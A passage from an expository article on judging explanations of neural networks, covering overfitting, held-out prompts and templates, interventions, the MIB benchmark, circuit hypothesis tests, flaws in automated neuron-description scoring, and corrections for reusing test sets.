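- If we can calculate AIC for both theories, we should go by that.
- If both scientists chose their theories by AIC, Annie's is the better bet, because she used more data.
- If we do not know how they chose, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

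Explanations of networks are usually closest to the last case. Even when a paper describes its search in full, there is no agreed way to count a circuit's parameters, so AIC cannot correct for the fitting and researchers have to use held-out prediction instead.

The argument depends on two comparisons of probabilities, and Lee, one of the critics listed in the encyclopedia, objects that there is no good reason to accept the second. Whether or not Lee is right, a successful prediction can fail to count against overfitting. An explanation fitted too closely to one sentence template will predict the network's behavior on other prompts from that template as well as a sound explanation would. The success is then about equally probable whether the explanation is overfitted or sound, so by Bayes' rule it is almost no evidence for either.

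Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out an advantage on the other side. A scientist who already has a hypothesis has a motive to fabricate data that fit it, or to discard data that don't, and may do so without realising. A scientist who has not yet formed the hypothesis has no such motive, so accommodated data are more likely to be accurate. Dellsén turns this into a difference in the probability of the hypothesis H with a rule for uncertain data D:

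new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D)

Suppose H has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.3 if they are not. If we are 99 per cent sure that accommodated data are accurate and 95 per cent sure that predicted data are, H has a probability of 0.795 with the accommodated data and 0.775 with the predicted data.

Dellsén does not deny that prediction has its own advantages, and accepts that this advantage of fitting an explanation to known data practically vanishes for people who gathered the data themselves. It should also be slight for GPT-2 small, since anyone can download the weights and rerun the prompts. It matters more for networks that only their developers can run.

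### New prompts and new templates

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe to the extent that a hypothesis would be unlikely to pass it if false. Held-out tests of an explanation vary widely in severity.

The easiest test uses new prompts from the same template. It can expose components that a search selected by chance, as in the example of the 1,000 circuits. If the prompts use new names, it can also expose an explanation that has memorised particular names. The flexible alignment maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* passed an ordinary held-out test and failed only when the names changed.

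This test cannot detect a mistake about anything the template keeps fixed. For example, it cannot distinguish explanation A (the network outputs the name that occurs once) from explanation B (the network outputs the first name). On 100 held-out prompts with the names in the original order, both explanations will be right on the same prompts, about 99 of them. B is false but as likely to pass as A, so the test has no severity for choosing between them.

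New templates are a harder test because they vary the wording and the order of the names. B fails on any template that puts the repeated name first. The researcher has to hold out whole templates, because a random tenth of all prompts would come from the same templates used for fitting. The number of templates then matters more than the number of prompts. An explanation that fails on one template in five would still pass a test with five new templates about 33 per cent of the time. The test needs 14 new templates for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one on which the explanation fails.

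Ordinary prompts cannot distinguish between explanations that agree about every output. For instance, testing A against the rival algorithm that detects the order of the names requires an intervention.

### New interventions

An intervention is a useful test when the explanation implies a definite result. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives an example from addition. The hypothesis is that a network adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and that certain activations hold the carry. The researcher runs the network on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and copies those activations into the run on 17 + 25, where the carry is 1. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 32 instead of 42.

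This test can expose an explanation that gets the outputs right for the wrong reason, but the choice of pairs matters. If the second sum is chosen at random, both sums have the same carry about half the time, and the hypothesis then predicts no change. Activations with no effect on the answer would pass all of those trials. Mueller and colleagues therefore use pairs in which the answer has to change for half of their test, so activations with no effect would score about 25 per cent overall.

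Researchers often fit an alignment map by maximising its success on this kind of intervention. Trying the same intervention on new sums tests whether the fit extends to new inputs. A different kind of intervention, such as ablating the supposed carry, is a stronger test of the mechanism because the map wasn't fitted to it. This test should also use new inputs, because in Li and colleagues' bracket networks, the effect of an intervention on familiar strings poorly predicted its effect on new ones.

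Even a new intervention may fail to distinguish between explanations. The coset account of group arithmetic passed a series of interventions, but it also passed them on a network to which it could not apply. Researchers can avoid this problem by working out what each rival explanation predicts before running any interventions, and dropping those for which the predictions agree.

### Worst-case inputs and retrained copies

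All these tests can miss rare failures. If an explanation fails on one prompt in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will contain no failure about 37 per cent of the time. Finding no failures in 1,000 prompts rules out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

A researcher can search for cases where an explanation fails by collecting prompts on which the network itself makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found that on such prompts, circuits for the two-names task mostly gave a different answer from the network. A researcher can also use a program to search for damaging interventions, as Bushnaq and colleagues did with "The princess lost".

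A worst-case search that finds no failures may have missed some that exist. A failure it does find may be on a bizarre input and hardly affect the explanation's average error on the prompts that people care about, so this test can rank two explanations differently from an ordinary held-out score. The test is therefore less useful for predicting typical behaviour than for ruling out a dangerous exception.

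The last kind of test retrains the network from a different random start. It suits claims about what networks of a certain design learn from a certain task, and it exposes explanations that researchers have tuned to the quirks of one set of weights. A retrained network can learn a different method, so a mismatch counts against the general claim but not against the explanation of the original network. Wu and colleagues' account of group arithmetic, for instance, fitted 55 of 100 networks without any visible departure, and the other 45 do not show that it is wrong about those 55. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, so the examples come from tiny networks.

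### Choosing cases on which the rivals disagree

Let A and B again be any two explanations that predict one of two answers, as in the example of 95 hits against 90. Both are right on 89 per cent of prompts, both are wrong on 4 per cent, only A is right on 6 per cent, and only B is right on 1 per cent. How many random prompts would we need to see that A is better?

Score each prompt +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, and the variance is 0.07 − 0.05² = 0.0675. The average over n prompts has a standard error of √(0.0675/n), so the expected gap equals two standard errors when

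n = 4 × 0.0675 / 0.05² = 108

Only about 8 of these 108 prompts help show which explanation is better, because A and B are both right or both wrong on the other 100.

Even with 108 prompts, the observed gap will exceed two standard errors only about half the time, because it varies from sample to sample. The researcher needs about 218 prompts to raise that chance to 80 per cent. If the prompts come in groups of five from shared templates, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, both figures triple, so 108 prompts become 324, from about 65 templates.

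A researcher can run the network on fewer prompts by first finding where A and B disagree, which requires only the two explanations' predictions. The researcher can generate 430 prompts, apply both explanations to all of them, and run the network only on the 30 or so where they differ. A should be right on about 26 of the 30, a lead of more than five standard errors. This avoids a substantial amount of computation when testing interventions, which can take many runs each.

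Scores on the selected prompts overstate A's advantage in ordinary use. To correct for this, the researcher multiplies the gap between the scores by the share of all prompts on which the explanations disagree. Here the gap is 6/7 − 1/7 = 5/7 and the share is 7 per cent, which gives the original 0.05.

### Random networks and random circuits

A method can score well on held-out data because it is flexible, not because it has found something the network learned. To check for this, researchers can repeat the whole procedure, including the fitting and the held-out test, on copies of the network with random weights. Without this control, the flexible alignment maps would have looked excellent.

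The control is easy to turn into a formal test. A researcher can repeat the procedure on 19 random networks and check whether the trained network scores higher than all of them. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest. However, random networks are a low standard, because a trained network contains a great deal of structure unrelated to the behaviour in question, and an explanation could beat the control by describing that structure.

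A second control keeps the trained network and replaces the proposed circuit with random ones. Two of the five tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) use this control, and the other three compare a circuit with an ideal. Each test has a null hypothesis, a claim that is rejected only if the data would be very improbable if it were true. A circuit passes the first three tests below if the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, and the last two if they reject it.

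| Test | Null hypothesis | Published circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full network on 40 to 60 per cent of prompts | None |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the network's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection from the circuit matters more than removing an irrelevant one, over 90 per cent of the time | Induction, docstring |
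| Sufficiency | The circuit matches the network better than a random circuit does, at most 90 per cent of the time | All four, against random circuits up to a certain size |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one, at most 90 per cent of the time | All four, against circuits from the rest of the network |

Two of the four published circuits, the two-names circuit and one that completes a date with a later year, are in GPT-2 small. The other two are in very small transformers. They are an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. Shi and colleagues also tested two circuits that other researchers had built into networks, and both behaved as the ideal requires.

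To get examples of irrelevant connections for the minimality test, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its new connections and measured the change in score. They repeated this thousands of times to see how much removing a presumably useless connection changes the score by chance. The two-names circuit failed the test, and about a fifth of its connections could be removed with little effect on how well it matched the network. For the date circuit, the figure was about half. Such connections are fitted parts that lengthen the description without improving prediction.

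The sufficiency test compares the proposed circuit with 100 random circuits and rejects the null hypothesis at the usual 5 per cent level if the proposed circuit beats at least 96 of them. The two-names and date circuits passed this threshold even when the random circuits had 90 per cent of the full network's connections. The docstring and induction circuits passed it when the random circuits had 30 per cent. These four circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, though none is equivalent to the network.

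Partial necessity gave less consistent results. When the random circuits came from the whole network, removing the proposed circuit was not always more damaging than removing a random one. For the two circuits in GPT-2 small, removing the entire network did less harm than removing the circuit alone when the replacement activations came from a run on an altered prompt, but not when they were zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

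A circuit passes the first three tests when the data are too weak to show that it fails. For example, the equivalence test would not reject the null hypothesis if a circuit outscored the network on 15 of 20 prompts, but it would if the circuit did so on 150 of 200. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The tests also do not require new prompts, so a researcher who is worried about overfitting has to run them on held-out ones.

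### How MIB scores circuits and variables

MIB compares methods for finding explanations, and much of its design serves to keep test data separate. Each task has a training set for finding a circuit or variable, a validation set for adjusting the method, and two test sets. Anyone can download the public test set to try out ideas. The private test set stays on a server, where researchers upload their circuits for scoring. In the two-names task, the private set contains names and objects that appear in none of the public data, which makes it somewhat harder than a test that only uses the same templates.

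For circuits, the starting point is a ratio called faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(network) − m(nothing))

Here m is a difference between the logits of two answers, one correct for the prompt and the other correct for an altered version of it, and "nothing" is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that recovers none of the behaviour has f = 0, and one that matches the network on average has f = 1. Since a circuit can also overshoot, MIB reports two scores. Both combine circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's connections to all of them:

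- The **circuit performance ratio** is the area under the curve of f against circuit size. Higher is better.
- The **circuit–model distance** is the area between that curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best.

If a method's circuits had f = 0.8 over half the range and f = 1.2 over the other half, its performance ratio would be 1, the same as a perfect match, but its distance would be 0.2. The distance is the better measure when the goal is to explain what a network does.

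Both areas give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with 50 to 100 per cent of the connections make up half the range, while those with under 1 per cent make up only a hundredth. A method that recovered nothing until it included the whole network would get a distance of 0.75, and random selection gets exactly that on GPT-2 small. The scores therefore barely reflect the quality of the small circuits that make the most readable explanations.

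Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known circuit for the two-names task. They could then measure how often a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. Ranking at random would score 0.5. The table shows their baseline results from April 2025.

| How the method chooses connections | Distance on the two-names task, GPT-2 small | Recovery of the known circuit |
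|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Approximate patching, one step | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Approximate patching, several steps along the inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Approximate patching, several steps along the activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Learning which connections to keep | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Similarity of activations, without interventions | 0.28 | 0.71 |

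Patching each connection produced the circuits closest to GPT-2 small's behaviour, but in the other network it was worse than chance at finding the true circuit. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and the two columns concern different networks, so these results don't prove that a circuit can predict behaviour well without matching the true mechanism. But five methods that are almost tied in the first column range from 0.28 to 0.81 in the second, so a near-perfect match in behaviour does not guarantee that a method would find the right parts. Across all the tasks and networks, the approximation with several steps along the inputs did best on average.

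The second half of MIB evaluates claims that particular activations hold a given variable, such as the carry in addition. The score is usually the proportion of interventions after which the network and the proposed algorithm give the same output. In multiple-choice questions, one proposed variable is the position of the right answer. In Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion weights, a fitted rotation scored 79 per cent on this variable, averaged over layers. Sparse-autoencoder features scored 48 per cent, less than the 56 per cent for single entries of the residual stream. No method did well on the carry. The rotation reached 31 per cent in Gemma and 52 per cent in a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, so either the methods cannot find the carry or these networks do not add in that way.

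MIB discards every example the network answers incorrectly before scoring variables, so the scores apply only to explanations of the network's correct answers.

### Compact proofs

All the tests so far depend on sampling or searching the inputs. A compact proof, like those Wu and colleagues used for group arithmetic, covers every input in a defined set, so there is no sample to overfit. A researcher can keep adjusting the explanation to raise the guaranteed accuracy, because the guarantee holds however the researcher found the explanation.

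The proof guarantees a lower bound on the network's accuracy, and the explanation is judged by how short it makes the proof and how high it makes the bound. Running the network on every input always proves its exact accuracy, but requires no understanding. This is quick for the networks that combine permutations, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has more than 10⁷⁰ possible 15-token prompts, so a proof about its accuracy has to avoid running them all.

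The shortcuts become less informative as the network grows, because the worst case that a proof must cover gets further from the typical one. Suppose an explanation describes the effect of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on every logit to within 0.1. If the errors are unrelated, their total for one logit will typically be 1.2 or less, so a right answer that leads by 10 will almost certainly stay ahead. But the proof must cover the case where all 144 errors have the same sign, so the total could reach 14.4 for each logit and 28.8 for the difference between two. That is more than the lead of 10, so the proof can't guarantee the right answer even though the explanation is excellent. Errors in early layers also pass through later ones, which can magnify them.

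A low bound is weak evidence against an explanation of a large network, but a high bound would be very strong evidence that the explanation accounts for the behaviour.

### A protocol for comparing two explanations

For networks of any realistic size, then, researchers have to rely on held-out tests. A fair comparison of two explanations could go as follows.

1. **Fix the error measure.** Before fitting anything, the researchers agree on which questions count, how often each kind should come up, and how to score an answer. For the two-names task, they might use the log score, with half the templates in each name order and a fixed share of interventions. They also agree on an error model, so that neither side can choose a flattering one later.
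2. **Seal the test set.** Someone outside both teams sets aside whole templates, a list of names and at least one kind of intervention that neither team will use. A server that accepts uploads, like MIB's, does the same job.
3. **Register predictions.** Each team submits its explanation as a finished program that gives a probability for every possible answer. The custodian applies both programs to the sealed cases, finds where they disagree, and checks that there are enough such cases to detect the smallest difference worth knowing about. The teams also record which explanation has the higher posterior probability on the data they used for fitting, and with what prior.
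4. **Score the rivals once.** The custodian runs the network on the chosen cases and scores both programs, calculating the standard error from differences between templates instead of single prompts. Both teams' methods go through the same steps on networks with random weights. If the gap is under two standard errors, the result is a tie, and breaking it takes a new sealed set, because anyone who revises an explanation after seeing the scores has started fitting it to the test. If the explanation with the higher registered posterior clearly loses, the researchers have found a rank reversal.

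## How a held-out score can mislead

A held-out score can mislead because it depends on the test as well as on the explanation. This is easiest to see with written descriptions of neurons and features, which researchers now produce and score automatically in very large numbers. Some researchers have begun to check what these scores measure.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

A good description of a feature should let someone predict which new texts will activate it. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used language models to write and test such descriptions. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and wrote a description of the neuron. Then a model that saw only the description and a passage predicted the neuron's activation at every token, a step called simulation. The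 score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for guessing.

Simulation is expensive because it needs a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced two cheaper scores based on yes-or-no questions:

- **Detection** asks the scoring model whether a whole passage activates the feature.
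- **Fuzzing** marks some tokens in the passage and asks whether the marked tokens fit the description.

Scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-weight Llama model cost about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. People also rated 81 of the descriptions, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), these two groups' systems dominate current practice.

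All three scores concern only what activates a feature. When OpenAI published the simulation method, it gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. That neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring description could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports that even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates.

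### Counting marks

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well a simple rule could do on these tests without access to the description. Much of the data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores feature descriptions and the results of scoring them.

The fuzzing tests had a flaw. Passages that do not activate the feature have more marked tokens than passages that do, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. In an activating passage, Neuronpedia's code marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the passage's maximum. In an inactive passage, it marks randomly chosen tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens in the activating passages. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the code does not mark in the activating passages.

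Chen's rule rejects any passage with exactly the number of marks that the code gives to inactive passages, and accepts all others. On 1,001 stored runs covering 500 features of GPT-2 small, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active passages accepted and the share of inactive ones rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.

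Chen found similar cues in other tests. The first two rows below give balanced accuracy and the rest give correlations.

| Test | Rule that ignores the description | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | Count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma 2 | Count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, Neuronpedia's short snippets | Predict a peak at the middle token | 0.720 | 0.478 |
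| Simulation, OpenAI's passages | Predict activity in the first five passages listed | 0.227 | 0.160 |
| Simulation, natural windows | Predict a peak at the best fixed position | 0.015 | 0.331 |

The counting rule has an advantage because Chen gave it the number of marks in the inactive passages. A version that uses only the unlabelled marks in a run scored 0.905 on GPT-2 small. Chen then kept this version unchanged and tested it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. Gemma had only 27 runs, too few to tell whether this version beat the language models. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them by rerunning the scoring code. The code reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 runs, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right.

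A cue can be present in the data without the language model using it. GPT-4, for instance, was not given the order of OpenAI's passages. To check the fuzzing scorers, Chen gave the inactive passages marks copied from active ones, which lowered the counting rule's score to 0.499. The Llama scorer's balanced accuracy changed by only 0.001, so it had not been relying on the marks. Gemini, the other main scorer, may have used a different cue, because it accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked. However, such passages may just be harder to judge.

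For the last row of the table, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text at random positions, so that the peak could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it was given the feature's own description, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's. With an open Llama model with 8 billion weights as the scorer, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. Descriptions can therefore carry information about held-out text, and a well-built test can measure that information.

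### Score levels and rankings

Chen concludes that the level of a score on the flawed tests is little evidence about the description, but Chen does not show that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong. Jev's scores put the features in broadly the same order on the short snippets as on the natural windows, with a rank correlation of 0.732. The scores were higher on the snippets for 44 of the 49 features, but a further experiment traced this gap to the length of the text rather than the position of the peak.

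This is only weak evidence that rankings are reliable. Chen planted a cue in the data to see whether the test for damaged rankings would detect it, and the test never did. But the cue had hardly changed the order of the features, so it is unclear whether the test could detect real damage. Chen also rescored two autoencoders whose scores differed by 0.03 in Paulo and colleagues' published results. Removing the cue changed the difference by only 0.004, but the rescoring had not reproduced the published order.

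Rankings can also be unstable for reasons unrelated to cues. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly while changing the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the description and its wording. Together these choices affected the scores more than the design of the autoencoder did. For simulation and detection, the ten best features on one random draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores stayed fairly stable, which hid this instability. Detection was the most stable score overall, and fuzzing was unreliable under every change. This kind of study would not reveal a cue present in every version of a test, because such a cue adds no variation.

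Chen proposes a reporting rule. Let S be the best score that any rule in a list fixed beforehand gets without the description. A score counts as evidence about the description only if

score with the real description > S ≥ score with a shuffled description

Jev meets this standard on the natural windows, since 0.331 is above 0.015 and 0.013 is below it. The stored fuzzing scores do not, even though the Llama scorer apparently did not use the marks. A sound scorer can therefore fail this standard because its test was badly built, and the remedy is to rebuild the test. The shuffled description has the same purpose as the random-network controls for circuits.

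### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

A test without cues can still use a poor measure of success. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that activates on pets. The test has six images, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron activates on the dogs and the cat. Recall is the share of images activating the neuron that fit the description, and precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron. Overlap is the number of images that do both, divided by the number that do either.

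| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animals | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, recall alone won't reveal that the description "animals" is too broad, and precision alone won't reveal that "dogs" is too narrow. Studies that show people a neuron's most strongly activating images and ask whether a description fits them measure only recall.

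Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. Both start from a correct description and labels marking the inputs that fit it. The missing-labels test deletes half of these labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, as if the description were too broad. A measure passes if its score falls for more than 90 per cent of neurons in every version of both tests. Of 18 measures, only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve.

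Most of the failures occur because real features are rarely active. Suppose that a feature activates on one input in 1,000, and a description fits those inputs and an equal number of others. The description is twice as broad as it should be, but its accuracy is 99.9 per cent and its balanced accuracy is 99.95 per cent. The error does lower its F1 score, to 0.67, and its correlation, to 0.71. Balanced accuracy, which Chen used for the fuzzing scores, is among the measures that fail the extra-labels test.

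Correlation passes only if the sample is fair. To save money, researchers usually run simulation on a mixture of the most strongly activating texts and random ones. With 25 of each, the random texts would include none of the wrongly covered inputs about 97 per cent of the time, and the overly broad description would then look perfect. In the extra-labels test on real neurons, correlation detected the added labels for more than 99 per cent of neurons with a fair sample but for only 60 per cent with the mixture. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but a description that covers every "stop" still gets a high simulation score.

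The two checks cover only two kinds of mistake, so a measure can pass both and still be poor. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a network's final layer. Correlation was best at scoring correct descriptions above wrong ones, but it did much worse with the mixed sample.

### Beyond the strongest activations

If researchers write and test descriptions using only the most strongly activating examples, the test can't detect a description that fails on weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions written from the strongest examples with descriptions written from examples of varying strength. Those written from the strongest examples were more specific and better at rejecting inactive passages, but they missed more of the weakly activating passages, a failure that a test on only the strongest examples would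 not have shown.

Testing every input instead is expensive when people do the labelling. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that testing one description of one image neuron this way would cost about $600. Random sampling is cheaper but would usually miss a rare concept altogether. They instead showed people mostly images that activated the neuron strongly and that a cheap image model rated as likely to fit the description. To correct for the uneven sampling, they weighted each image in inverse proportion to its chance of being chosen. This method reduced the cost about thirtyfold.

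Raters' mistakes are also a serious problem for rare concepts. The paid raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If 50 images in 50,000 show a lizard, a rater with this error rate would correctly label about 43 of them as lizards, but would also label about 6,500 other images as lizards. Oikarinen and colleagues used Bayes' rule to combine two ratings of each image with a prior probability that it fitted the description. With a prior from the same image model, this method reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

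The main study compared five methods of describing neurons, using 100 neurons from each of two image networks. The best method, which fits its descriptions to the whole range of activations, had an average correlation of 0.19. Two methods based on large language models scored only about 0.12, partly because they described the strongest activations too specifically. Held-out scores can also depend on a choice of prior. For one network, which method came second depended on the prior combined with the raters' answers, although the difference was small. The best method had learned from labels from the same image model that supplied one of the priors, which could have favoured it, but it also came first with a prior that gave every image the same probability.

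### Picking the winner on the test set

Even a well-designed test can mislead if researchers use it both to choose the best explanation and to report that explanation's score. Suppose that fifty explanations each have a true accuracy of 80 per cent and make independent errors. On a test with 100 prompts, each score has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The best of the fifty scores is typically a little over two standard deviations above the average, so the winner will score about 89 per cent on this test but about 80 per cent on 100 new prompts.

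Researchers held out the test prompts while building the explanations, but then used them to choose between the explanations. A larger test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the best score on 1,000 prompts would still be about 83 per cent.

One remedy is to require a higher score when there are more candidates. A single explanation chosen in advance needs 87 right answers out of 100 to show, at the 5 per cent significance level, that its true accuracy is above 80 per cent. If fifty explanations each have a true accuracy of exactly 80 per cent, at least one will reach 87 about 91 per cent of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, which raises the threshold to 92. At least one of the fifty will then pass only about 4 per cent of the time.

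Raising the pass mark to correct for the number of explanations compared makes real improvements harder to detect. On 100 prompts, an explanation with a true accuracy of 90 per cent has about an 88 per cent chance of reaching the uncorrected mark of 87, but only a 32 per cent chance of reaching the corrected mark of 92. It is often better to choose the winner on one set of prompts and score it on another.

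### Reusing the test set

The Bonferroni correction assumes that researchers list their candidates before they see any scores. In practice, they often test an explanation, see where it fails, revise it and test it again on the same cases. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues studied this situation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015).

Part of their analysis is a counting argument. If a researcher has received k yes-or-no answers from the test set, those answers could have led to at most 2 to the power k different explanations. The researcher has to correct for all of them, including the ones that nobody wrote down. With 1,000 prompts, a standard worst-case formula gives these margins of error at 95 per cent confidence:

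| How the explanation was chosen | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 4.3 percentage points |
| Best of fifty fixed in advance | 6.2 points |
| After 20 pass-or-fail answers | 9.4 points |
| After 20 exact scores | 27 points |

The actual error is usually much smaller than the worst case, but the table shows why a test that returns less information is safer to reuse.

Dwork and colleagues also used a simulation to show how much reusing held-out data can inflate a score. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no method could be expected to predict the labels of new cases correctly more than half the time. The simulated analyst found measurements that correlated with the label in the training data and kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the held-out data. This looks like good practice,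 because the analyst used the held-out data only to confirm the correlations. But a classifier built from 500 of these measurements was right more than 63 per cent of the time on both sets and about 50 per cent of the time on new data.

Their solution, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the researcher and the held-out cases:

1. The researcher submits something to score, such as an explanation.
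2. The program compares its average score on the training cases with its average on the held-out cases.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds a little random noise, it returns the training score. The researcher learns only that the score held up.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

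In the simulation, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy. When a few of the measurements predicted the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier. In theory, the number of questions Thresholdout can handle grows exponentially with the number of held-out cases, provided that few of the submissions are overfitted. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a method that can confirm a wider range of hypotheses.

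The formal guarantee is hard to use at the scale of most interpretability experiments. The theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out cases to give 100 answers accurate to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that they did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and their simulation worked with looser ones. For GPT-2 small, writing new prompts is usually simpler. Thresholdout looks more useful when new cases are scarce, as with carefully written templates or hand-labelled images. It also assumes that all the cases come from the same source, and it cannot repair a badly built test, so it would not have corrected the error caused by the marks in the fuzzing passages.

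### When to overturn the posterior ranking

Suppose explanation B has the higher posterior probability, but explanation A does better on held-out cases. How much this should count against B depends partly on where B's lead comes from. In the example of 95 hits against 90, B's lead came only from its shorter description, and about 71 prompts were enough to cancel it. Someone who only wants predictions can switch to A earlier, as soon as A's advantage is too large to be chance.

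It would be more surprising for B to do worse on new cases if its lead came from better predictions on thousands of varied cases that neither explanation was fitted to. Those cases were already a fair test of prediction, so B should also do better on new cases of the same kind. If it does worse, the new cases probably differ from the old ones or the test has a fault.

A possible fault in the test can greatly weaken the evidence from a held-out score. Suppose a researcher initially gives A a 20 per cent chance of being the better predictor. A sound test would clearly favour A 80 per cent of the time if it is better and 2 per cent of the time if it is not. A faulty test would favour A half the time in either case. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the test is faulty, a clear win for A raises the probability that A is the better predictor to 74 per cent. If the chance of a fault is 50 per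 cent, the same win raises that probability to only 38 per cent, and adding more prompts could not raise it above 43 per cent.

A held-out result should therefore overturn the posterior ranking when the researchers fixed both explanations in advance and A still wins clearly on new templates or interventions after a correction for every other candidate they tried. A should also do much better on the same cases than a rule that ignores the explanations. The case for A is stronger if B fails in a pattern that anyone can reproduce with a few new sentences, as with the first-name rule for GPT-2 small.

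A's lead is more likely to come from a flaw in the test than from a better explanation if a shuffled description scores nearly as well as the real one, or if the lead disappears when researchers draw new examples or change the text length. The same is true if A is broader than B and the measure does not penalise breadth. Researchers can often find out which it is by looking at the cases that decided the result. If the network did what A predicted, B was wrong about those cases, but if a scoring model misread B's description, the test needs fixing before anyone changes the ranking.
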